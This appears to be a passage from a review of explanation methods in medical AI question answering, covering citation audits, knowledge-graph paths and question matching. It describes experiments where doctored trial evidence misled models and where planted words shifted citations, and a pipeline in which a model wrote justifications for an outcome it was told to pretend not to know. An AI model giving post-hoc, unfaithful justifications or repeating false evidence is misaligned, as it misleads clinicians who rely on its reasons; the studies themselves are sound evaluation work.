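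To test GPT-4 as a judge, physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources. GPT-4's judgments matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but a consensus is easier to match than a single physician's judgment because it reduces the effect of individual mistakes. GPT-4 had also generated some of the answers it was judging.

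The team tested five models on 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models often cited web addresses that did not work. The fifth, GPT-4 with web search, avoided this problem and did best, but its sources still failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For Google's Gemini Pro, as few as 10% of answers were fully supported.

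If unsupported statements occurred at random, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7 to the fifth power). Just over half of the answers from GPT-4 with search were fully supported, so unsupported statements probably cluster in particular answers. A reader who finds one therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

Support varied widely with the source of the question. Only 30% of the answers GPT-4 with search gave to Reddit questions were fully supported, and the share was higher for questions from the Mayo Clinic and UpToDate. Forum posts often combine several medical fields and may have no settled answer, so fewer documents can back a reply directly. A clinician's question about an unusual patient may raise the same difficulty, though SourceCheckup did not test that.

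### Audits from 2026

Newer chatbots invent fewer sources, but some were still inventing them in August 2025. That month, Sidhu and colleagues asked nine chatbots six common questions about surgery, such as what the risks of gallbladder removal are. They asked each question once on its own and once with a request for references, and collected 1,249 references.

ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity gave no invented references. The rate was 2% for ChatGPT-5, 10% for DeepSeek R1, 25% for DeepSeek DeepThink and 34% for Grok 3. These rates also include real references that the reviewers judged irrelevant, so they combine two of the five faults. The samples were small, with only about 29 references in total from Grok 3.

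The four chatbots with any such references were also the four that gave references only when asked. They may have been writing references from memory while the others routinely searched the web, but Sidhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Sources that exist can still be poor. Three clinicians rated each source from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 had almost no invented references but scored lowest, at 2.39, and cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. Grok 3 invented some references but scored 4.28 because the real ones were mostly good. The two DeepSeek models listed their references at the end without linking them to particular sentences, so a reader could not tell which source was meant to support which claim. Gemini linked each citation to the relevant section of a web page and highlighted the matching text in its answer.

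Sidhu and colleagues did not check whether the sources supported the claims. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, did, though in a different task. They gave three models the reports of 97 randomized trials and asked them to judge the risk of bias, meaning the risk that the way a trial was run distorted its result. Each model answered a standard set of questions about each trial and explained its answers. A BM25 search then found the five passages of the report that best matched each answer, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither.

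The models usually reached the same conclusions as expert reviewers, but the passages supported only 60–65% of their answers. After the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, GPT-5's overall verdicts matched the reviewers' for every trial, yet the passages supported only about 63% of those verdicts. As in *MedCite*, whether an answer was correct was largely separate from whether the passages visibly supported it.

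The share without support probably overstates how often the trial reports contained none. Support rose steadily as the judge received one, three and then five passages, so some of the missing evidence was likely elsewhere in the report. The models could also answer that a report gave no information on a point, which no single passage can prove. GPT-5 was partly judging its own work, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, found less support in the same material. However, a clinician who sees only five passages beside an answer is in much the same position as the judge.

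### When the source is false

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a situation that none of these audits tests, in which a source supports the claim but is wrong. They started with 203 questions from systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organization that synthesizes medical evidence. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and came with the trials needed to answer it.

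The researchers then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials, leaving everything else unchanged. The replacement was a meaningless word such as "blirbex", a real medical treatment that usually did not fit the condition, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illicit drug such as mustard gas or heroin. Nine models answered the resulting 809 cases with and without the altered trials, and could reply "uncertain".

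Without the trials, the models were more likely to express uncertainty about the altered treatments. With the trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatment. Telling a model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. Telling it to be sceptical helped a little. Even then, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, at most 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did a model with medical training.

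The models' written reasoning seldom indicated that anything was wrong. One output included the objection that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment. Another included the guess that a SIM card might be some flat, absorbable material. For poisons and illicit drugs, up to 80% of the outputs gave no indication of a problem. In a case study of one small model, Mo and colleagues tracked its internal representation of the word "toaster" as it processed the altered trials. After about six mentions, the representation resembled that of a medical treatment. Inserting "toaster" into random sentences from other trials did not have this effect.

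The questions began with words such as "Given these studies", so a model that reported what the studies found was arguably following instructions. Mo and colleagues accept that models should generally follow the evidence they receive, and do not claim to know when they should not. But a clinician who asks a RAG system about a treatment wants to know whether the treatment works, and the system's prompt may well contain a similar instruction to answer only from the passages, as CORA's does.

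Clinicians can reject an absurd treatment, such as a bowling ball, without a language model's help. The more realistic risk is a real drug with false results, for example from a fraudulent or badly flawed trial. The models responded to the swapped-in medical treatments much as they did to the real ones, and a clinician might not notice such an error either. An answer that accurately repeated a false trial and cited it would score 100% on both citation recall and citation precision. The experiment used doctored trials, so it does not measure how often an ordinary search returns a false one.

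Mo and colleagues tested two remedies on two small models. In one, another model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence and added a warning to the prompt. In the other, the model first answered from memory and was then given its own answer alongside the evidence. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still usually followed the trial evidence. The warning might help more if the clinician also saw it.

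### Citations that played no part in the answer

A citation with none of the five faults may still be unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations are unfaithful by design when the system searches for sources only after completing the answer. In *MedCite*, citing after generation greatly improved citation support over citing during generation, but by this reasoning none of those later citations could be faithful. Citing both during and after generation produces a single list that mixes documents from the model's prompt with documents the model never received.

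When a model cites as it writes, the citation may or may not be faithful. One way to investigate is to change a passage and see whether the citation moves. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, refined a test of this kind from Wallat and colleagues:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer, add them to a passage that the sentence did not cite, and run the model again.
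3. They check whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that such a citation depends on matching words and does not show where the answer came from.

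Some sentences might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so the researchers subtract that rate:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

Subtracting the citation rate without planting can reverse a result. In one version of the test, the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the citation rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected the passages for being cited. After planting, 79–90% of the passages still had a citation somewhere in the answer, which would look like strong evidence of unfaithfulness without the comparison. Khan and Bhuyan note that the original test reported only the rate after planting, so the figure of up to 57% from Wallat and colleagues lacks this comparison.

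In the main version, the rate without planting was zero. The planted words drew the citation in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a fourth set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct final answers. This training did not make citations more faithful, although the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more.

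These percentages do not estimate how many citations are unfaithful overall. If a citation does not move, the model may still have answered from memory and then chosen the passage that fitted best. If it moves, the model may have treated the planted words as real evidence, since they do assert part of the claim. The tests used small models with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on general-knowledge questions, so rates for large models on medical questions could be quite different. Unlike the activation patching in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, the test does not require access to the model's internal signals, so a hospital could run it on a commercial system, provided it can edit the passages.

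If a hospital replaces an old guideline in its collection with a new one that changes the recommended drug, a model that relies on the passages should change its answer. A model that answers from memory may continue to recommend the old drug and cite whichever passage of the new guideline shares the most words with that answer. Whether updating the collection corrects the advice therefore depends partly on faithfulness, meaning whether the model relies on the passages it cites.

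## Knowledge-graph paths as explanations

A knowledge-graph path gives the clinician a chain of short facts to check instead of a passage to read, and each fact takes only seconds to judge. But each fact is a triple, made up of two concepts and one relation, and it usually has no place for the dose, the stage of illness or the exception that determines which treatment a particular patient should get.

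### What medical knowledge graphs contain

Many systems start from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US National Library of Medicine resource that combines medical vocabularies and gives all the names for a concept, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the same identifier. UMLS also records relations between concepts, and some systems take paths directly from it. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026) describes one such system, DR.KNOWS, which searches UMLS for paths relevant to a clinical note and adds them to a language model's prompt.

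PrimeKG, which several recent systems search, combines 20 sources on diseases, drugs, genes and anatomy into about 129,000 concepts and 4 million triples. Each triple links two concepts, so a concept appears in about 62 triples on average.

### From a question to a path

The question about the woman with a bladder infection at 38 weeks of pregnancy shows how a system makes a path, and how it can reach a wrong answer without a single false link. Suppose the graph contains four triples:

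| Triple (invented) | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli*, causes, bladder infection | Part of the paths to both drugs |
| nitrofurantoin, targets, *Escherichia coli* | Completes the path to nitrofurantoin |
| cefalexin, targets, *Escherichia coli* | Completes the path to cefalexin |
| nitrofurantoin, causes, red-cell destruction in newborns | On neither path |

Cefalexin is another antibiotic, and one that doctors can prescribe at 38 weeks.

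The system first links words in the question to concepts in the graph. "Bladder infection" is easy to link, but "38 weeks pregnant" may well become just "pregnancy", which loses the number of weeks, an important detail. *ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a UMLS-based linking program, then adds synonyms, a list of aliases (such as Tylenol for acetaminophen) and any name whose spelling is at least 90% similar.

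The system then searches for chains of triples that connect the question's concepts to a possible answer. Each triple counts as one hop, and the search can follow a triple in either direction. Here, the search goes from bladder infection to *E. coli* and from there to both drugs, so each drug is two hops away.

Developers limit the number of hops because the search grows quickly with each one. At 62 triples per concept, one hop reaches up to 62 concepts, two hops up to about 3,800, and three hops up to about 238,000, which is more than PrimeKG contains. The real numbers are lower because many chains lead to the same concepts. But a few hops are probably still enough to connect many unrelated concepts, so the existence of a path is weak evidence for an answer.

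Ranking comes next. ReGraM scores the triples near the question's concepts with a formula that rewards relevance and penalizes repetition:

score of triple t = 0.7 × sim(q, t) × w − 0.3 × (highest similarity between t and any triple already chosen)

Here q is the question, sim is cosine similarity, as in text retrieval, and w is a weight for the type of relation. For questions about drugs, Lee and colleagues give "treats" and "targets" a weight of 1.5 and "causes" a weight of 0.7. Suppose the triple linking nitrofurantoin to *E. coli* and the triple warning about newborns both have a similarity of 0.6 to the question. The relevance part of the formula gives 0.63 to the link with *E. coli* and 0.29 to the warning. The system keeps 15 triples, so it would still keep the warning in this graph of four, but real concepts often have far more than 15. Weighting drug questions toward treatment can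 therefore rank a drug's harms lower, at least where the graph records them under "causes".

Finally, a language model receives the remaining triples and writes the answer, and the system displays some or all of the triples as the explanation. Suppose the model answers "nitrofurantoin" and the system shows the path through *E. coli*. A clinician who checks both links will find them true. But the path to cefalexin has the same length and the same relations, so only the triple about newborns, which is not on the screen, favours one drug over the other. A search for chains that end at an answer finds reasons for that answer but can miss a contraindication, because a contraindication links the drug to something else.

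### Scoring paths before large language models

An earlier method, by Zhang and colleagues, matched consumers' health questions with doctors' answers through the graph paths between them. It used translation-based vectors, which treat a relation as a movement from one concept to another. Training adjusts the vectors so that, for a true triple, the vector of the first concept (h) plus the vector of the relation (r) lands close to the vector of the second concept (t). The score is the distance by which the sum misses:

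score = ||h + r − t||

If nitrofurantoin is (1, 2), "treats" is (3, 1) and bladder infection is (4, 3), the sum of the first two equals the third and the score is 0. If gout is (1, 7), the sum differs from it by (3, −4), a distance of 5, so the triple "nitrofurantoin, treats, gout" looks false. The same arithmetic makes similar drugs hard to distinguish. If cefalexin also treats bladder infections, its vector has to be close to nitrofurantoin's.

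The method then gives each path an attention weight, which is its share of influence on the match between question and answer. Attention weights usually come from relevance scores in this way:

weight of path i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all paths

Three paths with relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a developer can display the heaviest one as the reason for the match. Because these weights are part of the calculation, they are more likely to be faithful than a justification written afterwards. But the weights always add up to 1, so a path can look convincing just because the others are worse.

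### What the graph adds to accuracy

ReGraM, which appeared in January 2026, has a language model write the answer but restricts what the model may use. The model splits the question into up to three sub-questions, and the system gathers triples for each. If the system finds ten or more, the model answers from them alone. If it finds between one and nine, the model may propose more triples from the concepts it already has, and a second model accepts or rejects them. If it finds none, the model answers from memory and must begin its answer with "Based on general knowledge".

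When the model generates its own triples, the evidence behind the answer can include links that are not in PrimeKG. One language model generated these links, and another did not filter them out. Unless the display marks them, a clinician cannot tell them from triples that came from a medical database.

Lee and colleagues compared ReGraM with KGARevion, an older system that has a language model generate triples and then checks them against the graph. Both systems used PrimeKG and the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first two rows below and the inconsistency score are averages over seven sets of questions.

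| Measure | KGARevion | ReGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 46.2% | 54.2% |
| Short-answer accuracy | 31.5% | 36.0% |
| Short-answer accuracy on PubMedQA alone | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Inconsistency with the correct answer (lower is better) | 46.2 | 26.4 |
| Answers with hallucinations on the MedHallu test | 90% | 89% |
| Accuracy when none of the listed options is right | 22.0% | 19.7% |

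Lee and colleagues describe the fall in the inconsistency score as a 42.9% reduction in the hallucination rate. A language model assigns that score by rating how far an answer departs from the correct one, so the score captures errors of every kind. On MedHallu, where a language model checks answers for unsupported or contradicted claims, the hallucination rate barely changed.

The last row, where no option was right, is more relevant to a clinician. ReGraM did slightly worse there than the older system. Lee and colleagues think ReGraM tends to choose the most plausible answer among the triples it retrieved, which would give the clinician a wrong answer accompanied by genuine medical facts.

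Because both systems had the same graph, the comparison tests ways of searching a graph and can't show whether having one helps. Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025) at Emory University did test that in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, though for predicting disease rather than answering questions. They used the diagnosis codes from one hospital visit to predict which of ten diseases would appear in the record of the next. They measured how well a model ranked patients who had the disease above those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 1,000 training visits, the model scored 0.70 when its training included the graph and 0.66 when it didn't. Its accuracy was slightly lower with the graph (85.4%) than without it (86.1%). Logistic regression, a much older statistical method that used no graph, scored 0.69 on the ranking.

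### Weighing the evidence behind each link

On the screen, a triple that rests on many trials looks the same as one that a program extracted from a single abstract. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cite What You Explore*, published in October 2026, give every triple a support score:

support = 0.4 × (number of curated databases that list the triple ÷ 3, up to a maximum of 1) + 0.6 × text similarity

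To calculate text similarity, the BAR system searches PubMed abstracts for the triple's two concepts and measures how closely sentences in the top three abstracts match the pair of names. It discards any triple with support below 0.3. A triple found in three databases scores at least 0.40, so BAR keeps it regardless of text similarity. A triple in one database starts at 0.13 and needs a text similarity of about 0.28 to be kept, while a triple in none needs 0.50. This rule removed about 45% of the candidate triples.

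BAR also stores the sources behind each triple and their dates, so clinicians can open the sources themselves. However, the text part of the score measures only whether an abstract is on the right topic, because the calculation uses the names of the two concepts but not the relation between them. An abstract reporting that a drug causes a disease could therefore raise the score of a triple in which the drug treats it.

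BAR predicts whether a patient will receive a first diagnosis of one of eight diseases within 30, 90 or 365 days of leaving hospital, so it doesn't answer questions either. For each disease, it keeps only the part of PrimeKG within three hops and removes some triples from concepts that have more than 50. A language model then plans a search that starts from the patient's diagnoses, looks at up to five candidate triples at a time and revises the plan when a step fails. The search budget is larger for patients whose records alone leave the risk uncertain.

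In one example, the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood stagnate in the left atrium of the heart. The model first proposed a direct link from stagnant blood to a blocked artery in the brain, but that triple had too little support. It then found a longer path to ischaemic stroke, which passed through a clot in the atrium and then a clot carried from the heart. The longer path is easier to check because it includes the intermediate steps.

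On MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, BAR scored 0.82 on the same ranking measure, compared with 0.79 for the best of the other graph systems and 0.74 for the best model without a graph. This is stronger evidence than the Emory result that a graph helps, although BAR differs from the graph-free models in other ways besides its use of PrimeKG. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, removing the graph worsened BAR's predictions more than removing any other component did.

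GPT-4o judged 77% of the displayed triples relevant to the patient's risk on MIMIC-III and 74% on the newer MIMIC-IV. Two rival systems scored between 50% and 59%. Chen and colleagues call the share of relevant triples "citation precision", but it measures relevance, not citation support. As in *MedCite*, the quality of the evidence did not track the quality of the predictions. When the researchers stopped rewarding valid citations during training, many more of the displayed triples were irrelevant, but the predictions hardly changed.

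Two features of BAR's design help make its explanations faithful. The language model's reasoning can affect the predicted risk only through the triples it selects, so the model cannot add triples afterward to justify a conclusion it has already reached. When BAR finds too little support, it predicts from the patient's record alone and displays no triples, which happened in 16% of cases on MIMIC-III and 20% on MIMIC-IV. The explanation is still incomplete, because the prediction always draws on the patient's record too and BAR displays at most five triples. Chen and colleagues add that the medical correctness of the full reasoning has not been tested.

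### Where paths go wrong

Errors can enter before the search begins, when the system links words to concepts. Matching by approximate spelling is risky in medicine. "Hypoparathyroidism" and "hyperparathyroidism" are 92% alike by a common formula for spelling similarity, although one means too little parathyroid hormone and the other too much. A rule that accepts names that are at least 90% alike could bring in triples about the opposite disorder. BAR avoids this by dropping any diagnosis code that doesn't lead to exactly one concept, but this means ignoring part of the patient's record. A clinician can catch a wrong link if the display names the concept in full, but "hypo" and "hyper" are easy to misread.

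Missing triples are harder to notice. *QA2Explanation* (Shekarpour, Nadgeri and Singh, 2020) describes a system that searched the 2013 edition of DBpedia, a general knowledge graph. It could not answer "What is the population of Canada?" because the triple was missing, though it could answer similar questions about Germany. That gap was obvious because the system gave no answer, but a contraindication missing from a medical graph can leave a plausible path to the wrong drug. Gaps can also be large. By Lee and colleagues' measure, PrimeKG's coverage was 68% for questions about drugs and therapies but only 16% for questions about diseases and symptoms.

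Triples go out of date just as passages do, and an outdated one stays in the graph until someone removes it. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues call for better records of where triples come from, and the dates that BAR stores are a step toward such records.

Even a complete and current graph can lack the condition a decision depends on. Adding the triple "nitrofurantoin, contraindicated in, pregnancy" would catch the error at 38 weeks, but it would also rule the drug out earlier in pregnancy, when doctors do prescribe it. A developer could create a separate concept for late pregnancy, but would then need to do the same for every relevant age, dose, level of kidney function and combination of diseases. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe a precision-medicine graph whose relations have an evidence level and a confidence score. These show how certain a relation is, but the clinician also needs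 to know which patients it applies to.

A path can also be chosen to fit an answer that is already known. The Emory project is unusually open about this, because Wang and colleagues published their prompts. They proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4o picked the eight diagnoses most relevant to each disease.
2. A program found all the shortest paths in PrimeKG from those diagnoses to the disease, up to five hops long.
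3. GPT-4o chose up to five of the paths.
4. A language model received the paths, the patient's diagnoses and the true outcome. Its instructions were to reason as if it didn't know the outcome and never to mention it.
5. The researchers kept the explanations that ended in the right conclusion and trained smaller models on them.

The smaller models don't receive the outcome when they make predictions, so it doesn't leak into the test. But they learn from explanations that a model wrote to justify a known outcome. The paths are also specific to the disease rather than the patient, so two people with quite different histories get explanations based on the same five paths.

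When Wang and colleagues applied the trained models to patients with diabetes at another institution, the models ranked patients by their risk of heart disease and stroke about as well as chance (0.48 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). Accuracy rose to as much as 77%, but they attribute this mainly to a shift in how readily the models answered "yes". They also describe the explanations for these patients as more clinically plausible than before, so plausibility was a poor guide to how well the models ranked risk.

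Sometimes the answer does not follow from the path. Lee and colleagues describe a question about a patient with reduced bladder capacity and frequent urination. The triples that ReGraM retrieved pointed to interstitial cystitis, and so did its answers to the sub-questions, but its final answer was chronic cystitis, which was wrong. A clinician can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the path with the answer, just as they can when an answer does not follow from a cited passage.

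### What users make of graph explanations

None of the studies of these systems asked clinicians to use a path to identify wrong answers. The closest is the Emory evaluation, in which an MD professor and an MD/PhD student compared explanations for 115 cases. They preferred the model trained with graph paths to the untrained one in 96.5% of cases for clarity, 94.8% for its choice of evidence and 98.3% for correctness. But they saw the true outcome alongside the two explanations, so they never had to work out whether a prediction was wrong. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of training, because the other model had neither.

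Two studies with a general audience concern everyday facts. Shekarpour and colleagues explained each stage of a question-answering system in plain sentences. For the question "Did Tesla win a nobel prize in physics?", the explanation described how the system had matched "Tesla" and the prize to concepts in DBpedia but had then failed to identify the relation between them. A separate program predicted whether each stage had succeeded, failed or gone wrong, and the prediction determined the wording. Shekarpour and colleagues surveyed non-expert users, aiming to measure confidence, justification, understanding and engagement, and report significant gains in how users perceived the explanations.

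The survey measured perceptions rather than whether people caught wrong answers, but the idea is worth testing in medicine. A warning that the system had low confidence in how to link "38 weeks pregnant" would direct the clinician to the exact point where the nitrofurantoin answer fails, which a path made of true links cannot do.

*Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (Christmann, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2023) describes EXPLAIGNN, a system that builds a large graph joining people, places and works to the sentences, tables and database entries that mention them. The system shrinks the graph over several rounds to a handful of items, draws its answer from them, and shows them to the reader in its explanation. Christmann and colleagues conclude from a user study that end users can understand the answers. The study used questions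 such as who played a character in a film, so it is weak evidence about medical questions such as which drug to choose.

The most recent evaluation, *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, April 2026), tests a tool for developers. The tool turns a language model's reasoning about a diagnosis into a path and displays it beside a reference path from a medical graph. It flags concepts the model overlooked, links the graph doesn't support and steps that lead away from the correct diagnosis. On 530 examination questions, GPT-5-mini was right 81.5% of the time. A developer who had helped to design the tool noticed that the model often attributed fever to infection when it had another cause. After he added a few examples of such cases to the prompt, accuracy rose to 84.3%. He measured the gain on the same questions in which he had found the pattern, so it may be smaller on new ones.

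Xiang and colleagues also interviewed two associate professors and four students, all of whom worked on AI and had not worked on the tool's design. The study describes none of them as a clinician. All six thought the tool suited the way they look for errors in a model's reasoning. Two suggested that developers might struggle with the medical terms, so it is doubtful that such users could tell when a reference path was itself wrong.

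The check on individual links is also lenient. It accepts a link if any chain in the graph joins the two concepts, and it can follow the relation between a disease and its symptoms in both directions. Pneumonia and malaria both cause fever, so a step from one to the other could pass. More importantly for a clinician, the tool builds its reference path by searching from the concepts in the question to the correct diagnosis, which a developer can get from an answer key but a doctor with a patient doesn't yet know.

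## Pointing to similar questions already answered

Pointing to a similar question reuses an answer from a source that experts trust, so the system doesn't have to write a new one. The answer can still be wrong for the person asking if their question differs from the old one in a way that matters.

### When one question entails another

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *A question-entailment approach to question answering*, define a match between two questions as entailment, where question A entails question B if every correct answer to B also answers A, fully or in part. In one example, a 75-year-old who has had ringing in the ears for about twenty years asks for the latest news on it. That question entails "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?", because any answer to the short question also answers the long one. In another, someone whose mother has Alzheimer's disease asks how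 to help with her care and what financial support exists. That question entails "What resources are available for Alzheimer's caregivers?", whose answers cover part of the request.

The new question is usually more specific than the stored one, and the system drops details to reach a general question that already has an answer. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman want the system to do this, for example by matching a request for cold medications for a 30-year-old woman to the stored question "looking for cold medications". Read strictly, their definition rules out that match if even one answer to the general question is wrong for her. Some decongestants, for example, are a poor choice if she has high blood pressure. Dropping details can therefore easily produce matches that don't meet the definition.

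### From a new question to a stored answer

The method needs a large store of answered questions. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman built one called MedQuAD, with 47,457 question-answer pairs from 12 US health websites, most of which belong to the National Institutes of Health. Almost two-thirds of the pairs come from the medical encyclopedia and drug pages on one site, MedlinePlus.

A program generated these questions from page titles and section headings, using 37 question types such as treatment, causes and side effects, so none were asked by a patient or doctor. For example, a page about acromegaly, a disorder caused by too much growth hormone, has a section on treatment. The program turned this into "What are the treatments for Acromegaly?" and stored the section as the answer, along with its web address.

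The system answers a new question as follows:

1. A search engine compares it with the stored questions and returns 100 candidates. The index includes synonyms, so "wry neck" also finds questions about torticollis.
2. A classifier judges whether the new question entails each candidate. It uses logistic regression on five measures of similar wording, the relative length of the questions, the nouns and verbs they share, and whether they are of the same type.
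3. The system discards the candidates that the classifier rejects and ranks the rest by a combined score.
4. It returns the stored answers, each with its original question and source.

The combined score gives equal weight to the search engine and the classifier:

score = 0.5 × (search score ÷ highest search score) + 0.5 × (entailment score ÷ highest entailment score)

Suppose a candidate has a search score of 12 when the highest is 15, and an entailment score of 0.6 when the highest is 0.8. Its combined score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.775. Each part is measured against the highest score among the candidates, so a combined score near 1 means only that the search found nothing better.

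### Results on questions from the public

The classifier correctly classified 98.6% of question pairs based on questions from family doctors. On 850 pairs that each combined a question from the public with one from a health website, its accuracy was 73.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The doctors' pairs were probably easier, since the published example of a match is little more than a shortened copy of the original question.

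The main test of the whole system used questions from a 2017 competition at TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology. *Overview of the Medical Question Answering Task at TREC 2017 LiveQA*, by Ben Abacha, Agichtein and colleagues, describes the competition, in which five teams entered eight systems. The 104 test questions came from the public through the US National Library of Medicine. Judges graded each answer from 0 (incorrect) to 3 (correct and complete). The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged 0.637. It also worked by matching questions, and its developers had trained it on pairs of similar questions from the website Quora.

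Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman tested their system on the same questions after the competition. Its first answers averaged 0.827, compared with 0.711 for its search engine alone. They report a 29.8% improvement over the best competitor, but the real margin may be smaller. An average on this scale should equal the sum of the shares of answers that scored at least 1, at least 2, and 3. For the Carnegie Mellon system, the published shares add up to 0.755, which would reduce the improvement to about 10%. Different people also graded the two systems.

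Whichever figure is right, the first answer was usually wrong. It was correct and complete for 11.5% of questions and at least partly correct for 25%. The Carnegie Mellon system did slightly better on the second measure, at 26.5%. The higher average came mostly from answers that were incorrect but related to the question. For 54% of questions, a correct answer appeared in the first ten. These results predate modern language models, so they don't indicate how accurate a current system would be.

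Many wrong answers addressed the right type of question but the wrong subject, such as the treatment of a different disease. A reader can spot this mistake quickly because the stored question names the disease. Answers about drugs were worse than answers about diseases. Half of the test questions concerned drugs, but only two of the 12 sources specialized in them.

This gap may be even larger for anyone who reuses MedQuAD. *Medical Question Understanding and Answering with Knowledge Grounding and Semantic Self-Supervision* (2022) could use only the 16,423 pairs that were free of copyright. That is almost exactly the number left after removing the encyclopedia, the drug pages and the pages on herbs and supplements.

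### One detail that changes the answer

*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of questions that shows how a correct stored answer can become unsafe.

| | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored question | What antibiotic is recommended for Lyme disease? | Doxycycline |
| New question | What antibiotic is recommended for Lyme disease in a pregnant patient? | Amoxicillin |

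Doxycycline is the usual choice for adults, but it can harm the bones and teeth of a fetus. If the system matches the new question to the stored one, it recommends a drug that the patient should avoid.

Comparing the wording can score this match higher than a safe one. One of the classifier's five wording measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two questions share by the total number of distinct words across the two. After the program removes common words such as "what" and "in", the new question has six words and the stored question has four, all of which are also in the new question, so their similarity is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67.

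Suppose the collection also contains "How do doctors treat Lyme disease in pregnancy?", which has the right answer. It shares only "Lyme" and "disease" with the new question, because the program trims word endings but treats "pregnant" and "pregnancy" as different words. Their similarity is 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22, a third of the score for the unsafe match. The classifier's other measures might change the ranking, but none identifies which missing word matters medically.

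The 73.2% accuracy figure gives little idea of how often this happens. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman created non-matching pairs by combining questions about different subjects or of different types. They checked the labels by hand, but they did not set out to include pairs that differed only in the patient.

MedQuAD's design also makes the problem hard to avoid. Its question patterns have a place for a disease or a drug but none for a patient, so matching a question about a particular patient usually means dropping the patient's details. Contraindications and warnings have their own question types, so an answer about what a drug treats may leave out who should not take it. Some longer answers do include differences between patients. For example, children and adults need different treatment for Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a rare cancer, but this appears only well into the answer.

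Sometimes neither question mentions the detail that matters. A clinician might ask for the usual dose of an antibiotic without saying that the patient's kidneys are failing. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters that take account of the patient, uses profiles that include the severity of kidney impairment, with a measured value, and the trimester of pregnancy. The trimester would still be too coarse for the earlier question about nitrofurantoin, because 30 and 38 weeks are both in the third.

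### What has replaced the classifiers

Newer systems usually give similar questions or cases to a language model, which then writes a new answer. *MedBioLM* (2025) searches stored medical questions and answers by keyword. *DoctorRAG* (2025) combines medical knowledge with similar patients, and *MED-COPILOT* (2026) combines similar patients with guidelines. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests retrieving published case reports for questions that guidelines don't cover.

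Other researchers first try to turn a patient's long message into a short, standard question. *Improving Medical Question Summarization through Re-ranking* describes this as more promising than question entailment. But a summary drops details, so it could leave out the pregnancy before the search begins.

In the 2019 system, the pointer is faithful by design because the answer is the stored text. When a language model writes the answer, the similar question is just another passage in its prompt, and the model may not have used it. However, the model can change the drug if the patient is pregnant.

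Models do not reliably adjust their answers when a detail about the patient changes the usual one. Parekh and colleagues assembled 100 questions that each contain such a detail. GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer to 22% of them from memory and to 44% with ordinary retrieval from two articles that together contained the answer. The test required an exact match with the expected wording, so some of the failures were probably harmless. Gemini 3 Pro generated the questions and the researchers checked them all, but three reviewers with medical expertise agreed unanimously on the accuracy of the answer for only 20 of the 30 they examined.

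Parekh and colleagues raised the score to 82% by attaching conditions to the relations in a knowledge graph, such as "not during pregnancy". A language model classifies each condition as met, violated or left open by the question, and the system ignores any relation with a violated condition. Without this check, the same system scored 57%. Developers could attach conditions to stored answers in the same way. The check works only if the question includes the relevant detail, because the system does not exclude relations whose conditions are left open.

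Some systems outside medicine still return stored answers unchanged. To save computation, they use a semantic cache, which reuses an earlier answer when the vector of a new question is close to that of an old one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that similarity between two questions doesn't establish that the stored answer fits the new one. An added condition can change the right answer while hardly moving the vector.

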